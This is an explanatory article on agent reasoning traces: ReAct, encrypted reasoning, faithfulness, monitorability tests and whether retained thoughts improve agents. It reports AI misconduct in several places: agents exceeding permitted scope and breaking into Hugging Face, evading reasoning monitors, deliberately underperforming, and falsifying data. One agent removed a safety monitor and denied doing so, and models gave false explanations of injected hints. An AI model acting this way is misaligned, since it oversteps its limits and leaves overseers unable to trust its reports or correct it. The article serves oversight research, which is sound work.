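If developers can read a model's thoughts, they can build checks around them. Khan suggests comparing each thought with the tool call that follows, to detect when the agent plans one search and runs another. He also suggests having a second model score the thoughts and reject poor ones, or generating several alternative thoughts and exploring the most promising. With encrypted reasoning, the scaffold can apply such methods only to tool calls, explanations and results. It can still reject a bad search, but it can't detect the misunderstanding behind it before the model acts.

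When the thought is left implicit, it can't be used as a teaching example. The original ReAct prompt included complete trajectories, with the reasoning, as examples for the model to follow. An implicit-thought prompt can still include good sequences of actions, but these may not make clear why an expert ignored one result and followed another. The developer has to put that judgement into general instructions, such as "prefer a primary source when two pages disagree". The developer also can't take new reasoning examples from successful runs, because they never receive the reasoning text.

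Handing work to another model also becomes harder, because an encrypted block works only with the models its provider allows, while a written thought can go to any model. If an agent passes a job to a cheaper model or another company's model, the scaffold needs a task document that lists what the agent has established and what remains to be done.

Finally, one prompt may no longer suit every model. A scaffold that also supports models without native reasoning needs a second prompt that asks for written thoughts, and it has to choose between the two, as the search-agent framework with two prompts does. The choice also depends on settings, because Opus 5 can run with native reasoning switched off. It would then need the written thought, which its classifier may block.

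## The case for readable reasoning, and how far a trace can be trusted

When an implicit-thought agent gets something wrong, its developer can see the mistake but often not the reason. Suppose the Milhouse agent finds the right page and still answers "Homer Simpson". It may have misread the passage, confused two characters or given up on the page, and each needs a different fix. In the 2022 format, the developer would start by reading the thought just before the answer.

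### What people do with readable reasoning

Yao and colleagues examined their own agent this way, labelling by hand 50 randomly chosen HotpotQA runs with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones. Among the failures, 47% came from faulty reasoning, including runs where the agent kept repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that found nothing useful. In 6% of the successes, the agent had made up some of its reasoning or facts. A benchmark that scores only answers would count those runs as ordinary successes.

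The ReAct paper presents this readability as an advantage in its own right. People can read the thoughts to see the basis for a decision and to distinguish information the model already had from information it looked up. But the researchers did not test whether people understand the agent better when they read its thoughts than when they read only its actions. Some later work claims more. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* says ReAct's visible reasoning provides transparency into the mechanisms behind the final answer, but a reader sees only text, and how well that text matches the mechanism is an open question.

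Readable thoughts also let a person steer the agent. In the household game, editing two thoughts fixed a failed run. Yao and colleagues point out that the person would otherwise have had to type tens of actions. Changing only a few actions might not have changed the agent's later behaviour.

O'Shei argues that an agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it is going astray, so a bad run lasts longer if the people responsible for the agent can't read its reasoning. He concedes that reasoning is not always reliable, and he gives no examples. Operators can prevent some damage without reading the reasoning, because the scaffold can hold any call that deletes data until a person approves it. Readable reasoning helps most when each call looks harmless and the problem lies in the plan that connects them.

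Auditors want to know afterwards why an agent acted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes UK AISI's tests of the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where the agent often asked the user for permission to take certain actions and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those runs, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. An auditor who saw only the actions couldn't tell whether the agent had recognised this or honestly believed the user had agreed.

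After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, led the organisation's analysis of the attack. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), he wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the transcripts.

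All these uses assume that the reasoning tells people something about the behaviour. It could do so in three ways:

- **Causation:** the reasoning helps to produce the action.
- **Faithfulness:** the reasoning states what actually produced the action.
- **Monitorability:** an observer can use the reasoning to predict or detect the behaviour.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. If an agent writes "this is urgent" every time it is about to skip a test, an observer can predict that it will skip the test, even if urgency isn't the reason.

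### Does the reasoning cause the action?

Editing a thought in the household game changed what the agent did next. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same effect on a much larger scale in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They used three open-weight reasoning models and 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an expected item, in this case Albert Einstein, that the models almost always included.

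The researchers then placed a hint to leave out the expected item at the start of the model's native reasoning, written as though the model had produced it. An extreme hint included a hateful reason, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. A plausible hint included a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model then continued reasoning and answered.

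Each model answered each request 100 times without a hint, 100 times with an extreme hint and 100 times with a plausible one, for 45,000 answers in all. The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out and counted how often they acknowledged the hint.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Included the item, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
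| Included the item, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Acknowledged the extreme hint | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Acknowledged the plausible hint | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that text in the reasoning channel can change an answer. The request was identical each time, so the hint must explain the difference. Where the text appears also matters. In a smaller case study, a model treated the hint as the user's wish when it was in the user's message, and as its own decision only when it was in the reasoning.

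The experiment does not show that a model's own reasoning usually has this much influence. The hints were close to direct orders, and the lists had no correct answer to counter their influence. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 kept the expected item in about a quarter of its answers after an extreme hint, so a model can reason one way and answer another. An agent also receives tool results at each step, which might correct a bad thought or reinforce it. Hao and colleagues leave multi-step tasks as an open question.

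*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) provides some contrary evidence from ReAct agents. It attributes their success in tasks like the household game to close similarity between the worked examples and the task, not to the content of the thoughts. Both findings can be true, because a thought may change the model's behaviour a lot if it contradicts what the model would otherwise do, but very little if it is routine and agrees with it.

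### Does the reasoning state its causes?

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biased prompts could change a model's answers while its written reasoning left out the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found similar omissions in reasoning models.

Current models still have this problem. One of OpenAI's tests adds a piece of information, apparently a patient's opinion, to health questions to see whether it affects the answers. Over many runs, the addition shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the reasoning often gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than those of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The visible answer can therefore show an influence that the reasoning omits.

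The last two rows of the table above differ from the others because Hao and colleagues asked for an explanation after the model had answered. On average, the three models acknowledged extreme hints about 8% of the time. They usually gave an unrelated reason instead, such as a preference for scientists whose main contributions fell within the 20th century. They acknowledged plausible hints about 40% of the time on average, and one model did so most of the time. How often a model reports an influence therefore depends heavily on both the model and what it would have to report.

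There are two reasons to treat the exact rates with caution. First, the paper describes the follow-up question inconsistently. In one place it goes only to models that had left out the item, and in another it follows all 30,000 answers with a hint. If it followed all of them, some models had to explain an omission they had not made, which would lower the rate, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Second, the researchers counted an answer as an acknowledgement only if it restated the hint's reason and presented it as the model's own.

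They describe the models as concealing the hint, which suggests intent. As support, they report that Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it gave the false explanations partly matched patterns associated with flattery and dishonesty, with the strongest correlation, 0.56, for flattery. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from the smallest of the three models, and a model could also give a respectable explanation because people usually answer such questions that way. The explanation is unreliable for a developer whether or not the model intended to conceal the hint.

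Some agents, such as those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, lose their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. If that message is "Why did you do that?", the model has to infer a likely reason from its visible actions and answers, much as an outsider would.

### Does the reasoning help an observer predict behaviour?

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful if it gives a warning often enough. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a joint paper arguing that monitors could read a model's reasoning for signs that it intended to misbehave. They also warned that this visibility is not guaranteed to last, according to Crouse (2025) in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*. They did not know how much of it came from necessity, where a model has to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, and how much from propensity, where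 it could solve the problem without writing out its steps but tends to do so anyway. Necessity is a more reliable basis for monitoring because a tendency can change with the next round of training.

OpenAI's monitorability tests, which it introduced in 2025, measure how well this works. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. A grader supplies the correct answer. The tests are of three kinds:

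- Did a change that the testers made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take on a problem with few possible solutions?
- Does the output have some property, such as code that cheats its way past a test?

The score, written g-mean², combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without it that the monitor clears:

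g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it never clears a good run.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests in September 2026 and also used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Nobody encouraged either model to hide anything.

| What the monitor reads | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
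|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower score at most reasoning lengths; the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher score |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower score at most output lengths |

Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote no reasoning at all. At medium effort, Astra reasons much more briefly than Sol and scored lower in almost every test environment. But in the health test with the added opinion and in a test of destructive actions, Astra was still harder to monitor even when it reasoned for as long as Sol.

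On coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate, but a developer skimming the reasoning would be more likely to miss the workaround.

The better score for actions is only partly reassuring. In one environment, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less well. In two others, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Elsewhere the gain was real, because Astra's answers disclosed more about what had influenced them.

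A sensible thought in a trace does not always lead to a sensible action. In the runs from UK AISI's cybersecurity exercises where Astra was most likely to exceed its limits, it considered those limits in its reasoning every time and often exceeded them anyway. An operator who reads "this target may be out of scope" has a reason to watch the next tool call closely, but can't assume that the agent will hold back.

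### Why GPT-6 Astra could be harder to catch

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could avoid detection when it had a reason to. One measure is controllability, or how often a model follows an instruction about its own reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. A low score is good for monitoring, since a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it.

In March 2026, scores on this measure looked reassuringly low. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on a study of more than 13 leading models, most of which scored below 10%. Astra scored much higher, following the instruction 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 1.7%. UK AISI used a different set-up and measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Both tests show a large increase from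 Sol to Astra.

OpenAI does not know the cause. In the March study, reinforcement learning had made reasoning harder for models to control, but Astra became better able to control its reasoning during that stage of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the model by grading its reasoning.

Astra can also do more without reasoning in words. UK AISI measured how difficult a maths problem each model could solve without written steps, using the time such problems take as the measure of difficulty. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. This weakens the necessity argument, because a model that can solve a problem without written steps doesn't need to leave a readable trace.

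When OpenAI deliberately set Astra against its monitors, the results varied with what the monitor could read:

- In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it reason less, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every one. In another test, the same kind of notice made little difference.
- When OpenAI gave Astra a normal coding task along with a secret sabotage task, such as disabling monitoring, Astra sometimes got past monitors that read only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that read the full trajectory caught almost every attempt, though OpenAI's live system sometimes gave the incident too low a priority.
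- When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on an evaluation and hide that it was doing so, the monitors mostly failed. On one set of questions, the monitor for reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

Deliberately poor work is the hardest case to detect because the model's actions look the same as in an honest failure. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. A low score on an ordinary evaluation would then not prove that a model lacks an ability.

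OpenAI notes that most of the evasion happened because testers had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security rules than Sol in most of its alignment tests. When Astra had to solve a maths problem that needed long reasoning and hide the work from a monitor, the monitor always detected it. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk is therefore mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls OpenAI's confidence on this point unjustified. Failing to find an ability in a few tests is indeed weaker evidence than finding one, though the maths test did test for this ability directly.

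The trend remains despite these caveats. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it "very valid" to worry that models could learn to evade monitors completely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. He adds that monitors that also see the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

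There is less evidence about agents than about single answers. UK AISI could not complete its agentic tests of Astra's monitorability. From single-turn tests, it reports that the raw reasoning is generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models. It also found preliminary signs that the reasoning gets harder to read in the later turns of a task. If this is confirmed, a long ReAct run would be least readable near the end, where a developer often most needs to know what went wrong.

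### Who can still read the reasoning

Providers can still monitor encrypted reasoning because they can read it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it extended its misalignment monitoring to all tool-using traffic from outside customers. The monitor checks the native reasoning together with the tool calls and their results. OpenAI therefore has better information than a customer would get from the reasoning or the actions alone, and it can also compare behaviour across many customers.

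OpenAI's monitor, however, looks for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a security control. If a company's support agent has misread the refund policy, OpenAI has no particular reason to look for the error and probably lacks the context to recognise it. The company could have found it by reading a few of the agent's thoughts.

Outside testers depend on the access the provider grants. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare how often Astra suspected a test with how often the older GPT-5.5 did. UK AISI planned to rely on reasoning summaries for some of its monitoring, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing from OpenAI's user API on long simulated cybersecurity runs.

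Researchers without special access can't read a closed model's raw reasoning or run experiments that alter it. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because the models' reasoning isn't public. Anthropic's API also verifies that Claude produced each reasoning block, so an outsider can't insert a hint to test its effect. The provider could run that experiment, but nobody else could independently check the result.

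This is a drawback of the providers' policy, even if their concern about distillation is sound. The same company trains the model, reads its reasoning, decides what counts as an incident and chooses how much to publish. To its credit, OpenAI has published unflattering results about Astra, but the public knows about Astra's lower monitorability mainly because OpenAI chose to measure and report it. Giving vetted auditors access to raw reasoning would make the public less dependent on such choices, without giving the reasoning to everyone who might train a model on it.

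### What each kind of record can support

Without the native reasoning, a developer usually has to rely on a combination of four records, each of which is good evidence for only some claims.

| Record | What it can support | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Written thought | What the model had just written before it acted, and any misunderstanding in that text | Whether the thought led to the action, especially if the model had already reasoned in a hidden channel |
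| Reasoning summary | The main ideas in the native reasoning, if the summary is accurate | What the summary left out, or what happened at steps without one |
| Later explanation | A possible reason, which someone can compare with other evidence | What actually led to the action |
| Action log | What the agent did, in what order and with what result | Whether a bad result came from a mistake, a lack of ability or a choice |

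A model can probably shape its written thoughts more easily than its native reasoning, because written thoughts are part of its output. In the March study, the models followed instructions about their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, while most followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time. Written thoughts are therefore probably a worse place to look for something the model has a reason to leave out. They are still useful for finding honest mistakes, which are what most developers are looking for.

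Summaries add another step at which information can be lost. Even an accurate summary will omit any influence on the answer that the native reasoning omits, and a summary may also drop a brief doubt that the reasoning includes. A warning in a summary is therefore worth following up, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the run was safe.

An agent's account of its own work needs the most checking. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs, far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But in answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports.

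The action log is the best place to start because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. The scaffold should record each tool call and its result as they happen, where the agent has no permission to change them. For agents that edit files, the log should also include the file changes, since a command such as "run the migration script" shows little of what the script did.

A case at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how far an agent's reports can diverge from its actions and reasoning. As SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* describes it, GPT-6 Astra was doing routine programming work for a developer and removed a safety monitor from the code. It reported that the work was complete without mentioning the removal. When the developer asked, it denied removing the monitor. The agent had considered the monitor's protection and interpreted its assignment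 as permission to remove the monitor, which OpenAI presumably learned from the agent's reasoning.

The report alone would have raised no concern, and the agent would have given a false answer if asked. The code showed what had happened but not why. Only the reasoning suggested that the agent had known about the protection, and it did not establish whether the agent had misunderstood the assignment or found an excuse. OpenAI could examine the report, the agent's answers, the code and the reasoning, but according to SMARTmania it still has no satisfactory explanation.

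## Do written or retained thoughts make agents act better?

An agent's reasoning can improve its actions even when it is a poor record of why the agent took them. A scaffold's developer must decide whether to ask the model for a written thought before each action, and whether to send its earlier native reasoning back on later steps. Most of the evidence on written thoughts comes from models that had no native reasoning, and the best evidence on retained reasoning comes from fairly small open-weight models. This evidence doesn't settle either question for an agent on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but it gives a fair idea of what to expect.

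### What the 2022 experiments found

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts that omitted parts of it. The action-only prompt used the same worked examples without the thoughts. The reasoning-only prompt kept the thoughts but removed the actions and results, so the model had to answer from memory. A third prompt contained only questions and answers.

They ran all four on HotpotQA, the source of the Milhouse question, and on FEVER, where the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't have enough information to tell. They left out the prompts without actions on the two interactive tasks, ALFWorld (the household game) and WebShop (a simulated store where the agent has to buy a product that fits a shopper's description). The scores are percentages for PaLM-540B. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts.

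| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Best combination of ReAct and majority vote | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |

Adding written thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on HotpotQA and FEVER, ten on WebShop and 26 on ALFWorld. Even the weakest ReAct prompt on ALFWorld (48%) beat the best action-only prompt, so the result did not depend on a lucky prompt. On ALFWorld tasks that involved two objects, however, the best ReAct and action-only prompts tied at 41%.

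ReAct scored lower on HotpotQA than both reasoning alone and the plain question-and-answer prompt. Faulty reasoning may explain the lower score, since it caused almost half of ReAct's failures in the runs that the researchers labelled by hand, but only 16% of the failures with reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues think the fixed cycle of thought, action and result left the model less freedom in how it reasoned. Invented facts or reasoning, however, caused none of ReAct's failures and 56% of those with reasoning alone. The best HotpotQA score came from running ReAct first and, if it hadn't finished within seven steps, taking a majority vote of reasoning-only answers.

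Another test on ALFWorld limited what the thoughts could contain. The model could restate its goal and current subgoal, but the examples no longer showed it working out when a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best score fell from 71% to 53%, which suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered as well as their presence.

The benefit also depended on the model. With the smaller 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four prompts on HotpotQA. After the researchers trained these models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best.

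In the ReAct experiments, PaLM could reason verbally only in its written output, so the action-only prompt removed all of its verbal reasoning. The results are therefore evidence that reasoning between steps helps, and a current model can do that reasoning natively. They cannot show what a written thought adds when the model has already reasoned about the same step.

### Similar examples or useful thoughts?

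*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) is the published version of their critique of ReAct's brittleness. They repeated the ALFWorld and WebShop tests on models from 2023 and 2024, changing one part of the prompt at a time. Some versions moved or replaced the thoughts in the worked examples, and others altered the examples themselves. These are some of the ALFWorld success rates, in percent.

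| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed actions added to the examples | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Objects in the examples renamed with synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
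| Both examples from a different type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The stock phrase told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, with no information about the task. In the last row, every model failed more than 90% of the time when given two examples of the wrong task type. This is the most striking result because all ALFWorld tasks take place in the same simulated household, and an example of heating food already includes finding an object and putting it somewhere.

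Bhambri and colleagues conclude from this that the model largely copies examples similar to its task, and that the position and content of the thoughts have little influence. They also report that in 40% of cases GPT-3.5 Instruct followed a thought with an action that the game rejected.

How closely the examples match the task matters a lot, but it can't explain the 2022 gain. Yao and colleagues gave both agents the same examples, removing only the thoughts for the action-only agent, and the agent with thoughts still did 26 points better. This sensitivity to the examples isn't unique to ReAct. When Bhambri and colleagues moved all the thoughts to the start and also used two examples of the wrong type, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4%.

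The first two rows of the table pose the more serious challenge. Among newer models, removing the thoughts helped GPT-3.5 Turbo and especially GPT-4, but hurt GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude 3 Opus. Even before reasoning models arrived, writing a thought before each action evidently did not reliably improve performance. The claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters is weaker, because Claude 3 Opus lost almost half its successes when the stock phrase replaced its thoughts. Moving the thoughts to the start still leaves the agent with a written plan, so it tests only where the reasoning should go, not whether the agent needs it.

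Some of the results are unreliable. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per prompt, but the published margins of error, about ten points either way, seem to be calculated for 100 games. For 60, they should be nearer 13 points. On WebShop, every model scored below 9% with every prompt, compared with 40% in the original study. The researchers attribute the gap to a different sample of shopping requests. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it kept adding justifications that the scaffold could not parse.

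A structured tool call avoids that last problem. The lesson about examples still applies to scaffolds that include worked trajectories, but many current agents get only instructions and tool descriptions, with no examples to copy.

### A thought as a tool call

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) described a way to get a written thought from an agent that uses structured tool calls. The developer declares a tool named "think" that takes the thought as its only argument, a text string. The tool itself does nothing, as Willison pointed out in *The "think" tool* (2025). The model calls it, the scaffold records the text, and the model continues with that text in its context. The call is in effect a ReAct thought sent through the tool interface.

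Anthropic tested its "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, which simulates customer service conversations in which the agent must follow company policies. In the airline part, the share of tasks completed on a single attempt rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when the agent had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to think about requests. Without those examples, the tool did about as well as the model's built-in extended thinking, and both scored well below 0.570. In the easier retail part, the tool alone raised the score from 0.783 to 0.812. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, Anthropic measured an average gain of 1.6%.

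The think tool alone did not produce the large airline gain. Anthropic never combined the example prompt with extended thinking, so the examples may account for most of the improvement. The comparison also put native reasoning at a disadvantage, because extended thinking then took place before the model began its response, while the think tool let the model stop and consider each new result. Interleaved thinking arrived two months later.

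In December 2025 Anthropic added a note to the post recommending extended thinking over a think tool "in most cases", because extended thinking had improved and now offered similar benefits with better performance. The note contains no scores, so the recommendation rests on the company's judgement. It is still the most direct advice available, and it favours the implicit-thought design. A think tool could also trigger a reasoning-extraction refusal on the Claude models that screen for it.

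Anthropic found no benefit from the tool when the agent needed only one call or several parallel ones, or when it had few rules to follow. This is consistent with the 2022 results, where the thoughts most helped agents that had to take many dependent steps.

### Telling a model to leave out its thoughts

A developer who wants actions without written reasoning may instruct the model to give only the next action. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models often don't comply. They tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with various combinations of settings and instructions. Another model judged whether the text before each answer contained an actual step of inference, such as a calculation or an elimination, and agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

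When native reasoning was switched off, the models reasoned in their ordinary replies instead. They did this least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out some inference in 99.9% of its open-ended answers.

A strict instruction to give only the answer worked better. Across the five models that allow thinking to be fully disabled, it raised the share of open-ended replies containing only the answer from almost zero to roughly 40%, but accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed fairly stable.

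These were single questions, so the size of the loss may not carry over to agents. Choosing a tool from a short list is a bit like answering a multiple-choice question, while writing a search query or a patch is open-ended. The accuracy loss was measured on models with native reasoning turned off, which could reason in words only in their visible text. It is a good reason not to forbid written reasoning on such a model, for example Claude Opus 5 with thinking disabled, but it is weak evidence about a model that has already reasoned in its own channel.

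The result also makes the value of written thoughts harder to measure. An agent may write thoughts even when told not to, so the experimenter has to check the output. The action-only prompts of 2022 avoided this problem by showing the model examples without thoughts.

### What an agent loses when its earlier reasoning goes

A native-reasoning agent thinks again at every step, so it may not need the reasoning from previous steps. *Think or Remember* tests this by running an agent for a few steps, then continuing twice from the same point. In the Keep condition, each prompt contains all the earlier reasoning. In the Drop condition, the actions and results remain, but the earlier reasoning blocks are empty. The agent can still produce new reasoning in both conditions.

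The main experiments used four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One task was a version of HotpotQA in which the agent opens numbered paragraphs without seeing their titles. The other was ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks such as changing a substance's state of matter. In this table, "cost" is the total computation under Drop divided by the total under Keep, assuming the server can reuse its computation for text the model has already written.

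| Model | HotpotQA solved, Keep | HotpotQA solved, Drop | Cost | ScienceWorld solved, Keep | ScienceWorld solved, Drop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47 of 122 | 30 | 0.70 | 17 of 126 | 18 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 of 165 | 42 | 0.81 | 16 of 103 | 12 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39 of 88 | 19 | 0.92 | 19 of 119 | 18 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | – | 7 of 52 | 7 | 1.94 |
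| gpt-oss-20b | 41 of 195 | 23 | 0.92 | 3 of 88 | 20 | 1.20 |

On HotpotQA, dropping the reasoning lowered every model's score by between 9 and 23 percentage points. A repeat with Qwen3-8B on mostly the same questions showed an 11-point loss, so the result isn't a fluke of one run. Costs were slightly lower under Drop, but the margins of error include zero difference.

Dropping earlier reasoning made no clear difference to the Qwen models' success on ScienceWorld. When a second run kept the reasoning and began from the same starting points, Qwen3-8B solved 19 tasks instead of 16 and Qwen3-32B solved four instead of seven, so gaps of three or four tasks are well within run-to-run variation. But three of the four models used 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation without their earlier reasoning.

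The difference between the two tasks probably comes from where the useful information is. A HotpotQA agent draws partial conclusions from several paragraphs, and its actions show only which paragraphs it opened. In ScienceWorld, the results of the actions already describe much of the situation. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B lost less when the paragraph titles were visible, dropping from 53 to 47 correct answers out of 92.

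By contrast, gpt-oss-20b did much worse on ScienceWorld when its reasoning was kept. OpenAI's prompt format for this model removes reasoning from completed earlier turns, so the Keep condition gave it a history in an unfamiliar form. The format can't be the whole explanation, because on HotpotQA the same model did better with its reasoning kept. Still, small formatting choices can have large effects. When the researchers removed the empty markers that Drop leaves behind, the typical cost for Qwen3-8B rose from 1.4 to 7.3 times that of Keep.

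Old reasoning can also make an agent act worse. In one long run, the larger hosted model Qwen3.7-Plus repeated the same 371-token block of reasoning and the same action at its 60th and 66th calls. Yao and colleagues described similar loops in 2022 in agents whose thoughts were visible.

Reasoning that doesn't fit the situation seems to be worse than none. In another ScienceWorld test, the researchers replaced each of Qwen3-8B's earlier thoughts with text from a pool of recorded reasoning. The agent solved six of 111 tasks, compared with 14 under both Keep and Drop, and its typical cost was five times that of Keep. When they kept only the first ten tokens of each real thought, it solved 20. Qwen3-4B did not benefit from the ten-token version, so shortening thoughts doesn't reliably help. The replacement test suggests that scaffolds may hurt performance if they keep reasoning after removing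 the results it refers to.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models. In 159 paired ScienceWorld runs that the researchers left out of their main analysis, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 91 times with its reasoning and 87 times without it, and needed fewer calls without it. The researchers also sent every result to the open models as a user message, which differs from how Claude and GPT models handle reasoning during tool use. OpenAI says its models do best with their earlier reasoning, but this is the company's account of its own product.

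Some providers now keep reasoning for longer by default. According to *Think or Remember*, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 returned reasoning only from the current turn, while GPT-5.6 returns it from all available compatible turns. That could help with a follow-up question but interfere with a new task. When Qwen3-8B carried its full history from one ScienceWorld task to the next, it solved 17 of 96 new tasks, compared with 30 when it started fresh. The loss was also 13 tasks with the old reasoning removed (13 solved, compared with 26), so old actions and results were enough to cause it. When the agent carried its history, it often did not reason at all at the start of a later task.

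### Why dropping reasoning can cost more

Dropping reasoning shortens the next prompt but doesn't always save money. There are two reasons for this, one involving the server and the other the agent.

Servers keep a prefix cache, a store of the work already done on the beginning of a conversation. They can reuse it only up to the first change. *Think or Remember* expresses the cost of a run, when reading and writing a token cost the same, as

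C = cN + βQ

Here N is the number of tokens the server processes, counting repeats, and c is the compute needed to process each one. Q is the number of times a token attends to an earlier token in its context, and β is the compute needed each time. Keeping old reasoning increases Q, because every later token attends to it. Dropping it increases N, because the server must reprocess whatever came after it.

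Suppose r tokens of reasoning come after H tokens of history and before an answer or action of a tokens. If the server can reuse text that the model wrote, the two costs are equal after L* further tokens:

L* = (a / r) × (c/β + H + (a + 1)/2)

For Qwen3.6-27B, c/β is about 124,000. With 20,000 tokens of history, 2,000 of reasoning and a seven-token answer, keeping the reasoning takes less computation than dropping it for only about 500 more tokens. If the model writes a 4,000-token command instead, keeping the reasoning takes less computation for about 290,000 more tokens, because dropping it would force the server to process the whole command again. By this measure, an agent that makes short tool calls soon saves computation by dropping its reasoning.

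Agents usually write different text when their earlier reasoning is dropped, which that calculation doesn't account for. For Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, dropping the reasoning raised the cost by about three-quarters, almost entirely because the agent did different and longer work, having to reconstruct plans it could no longer see.

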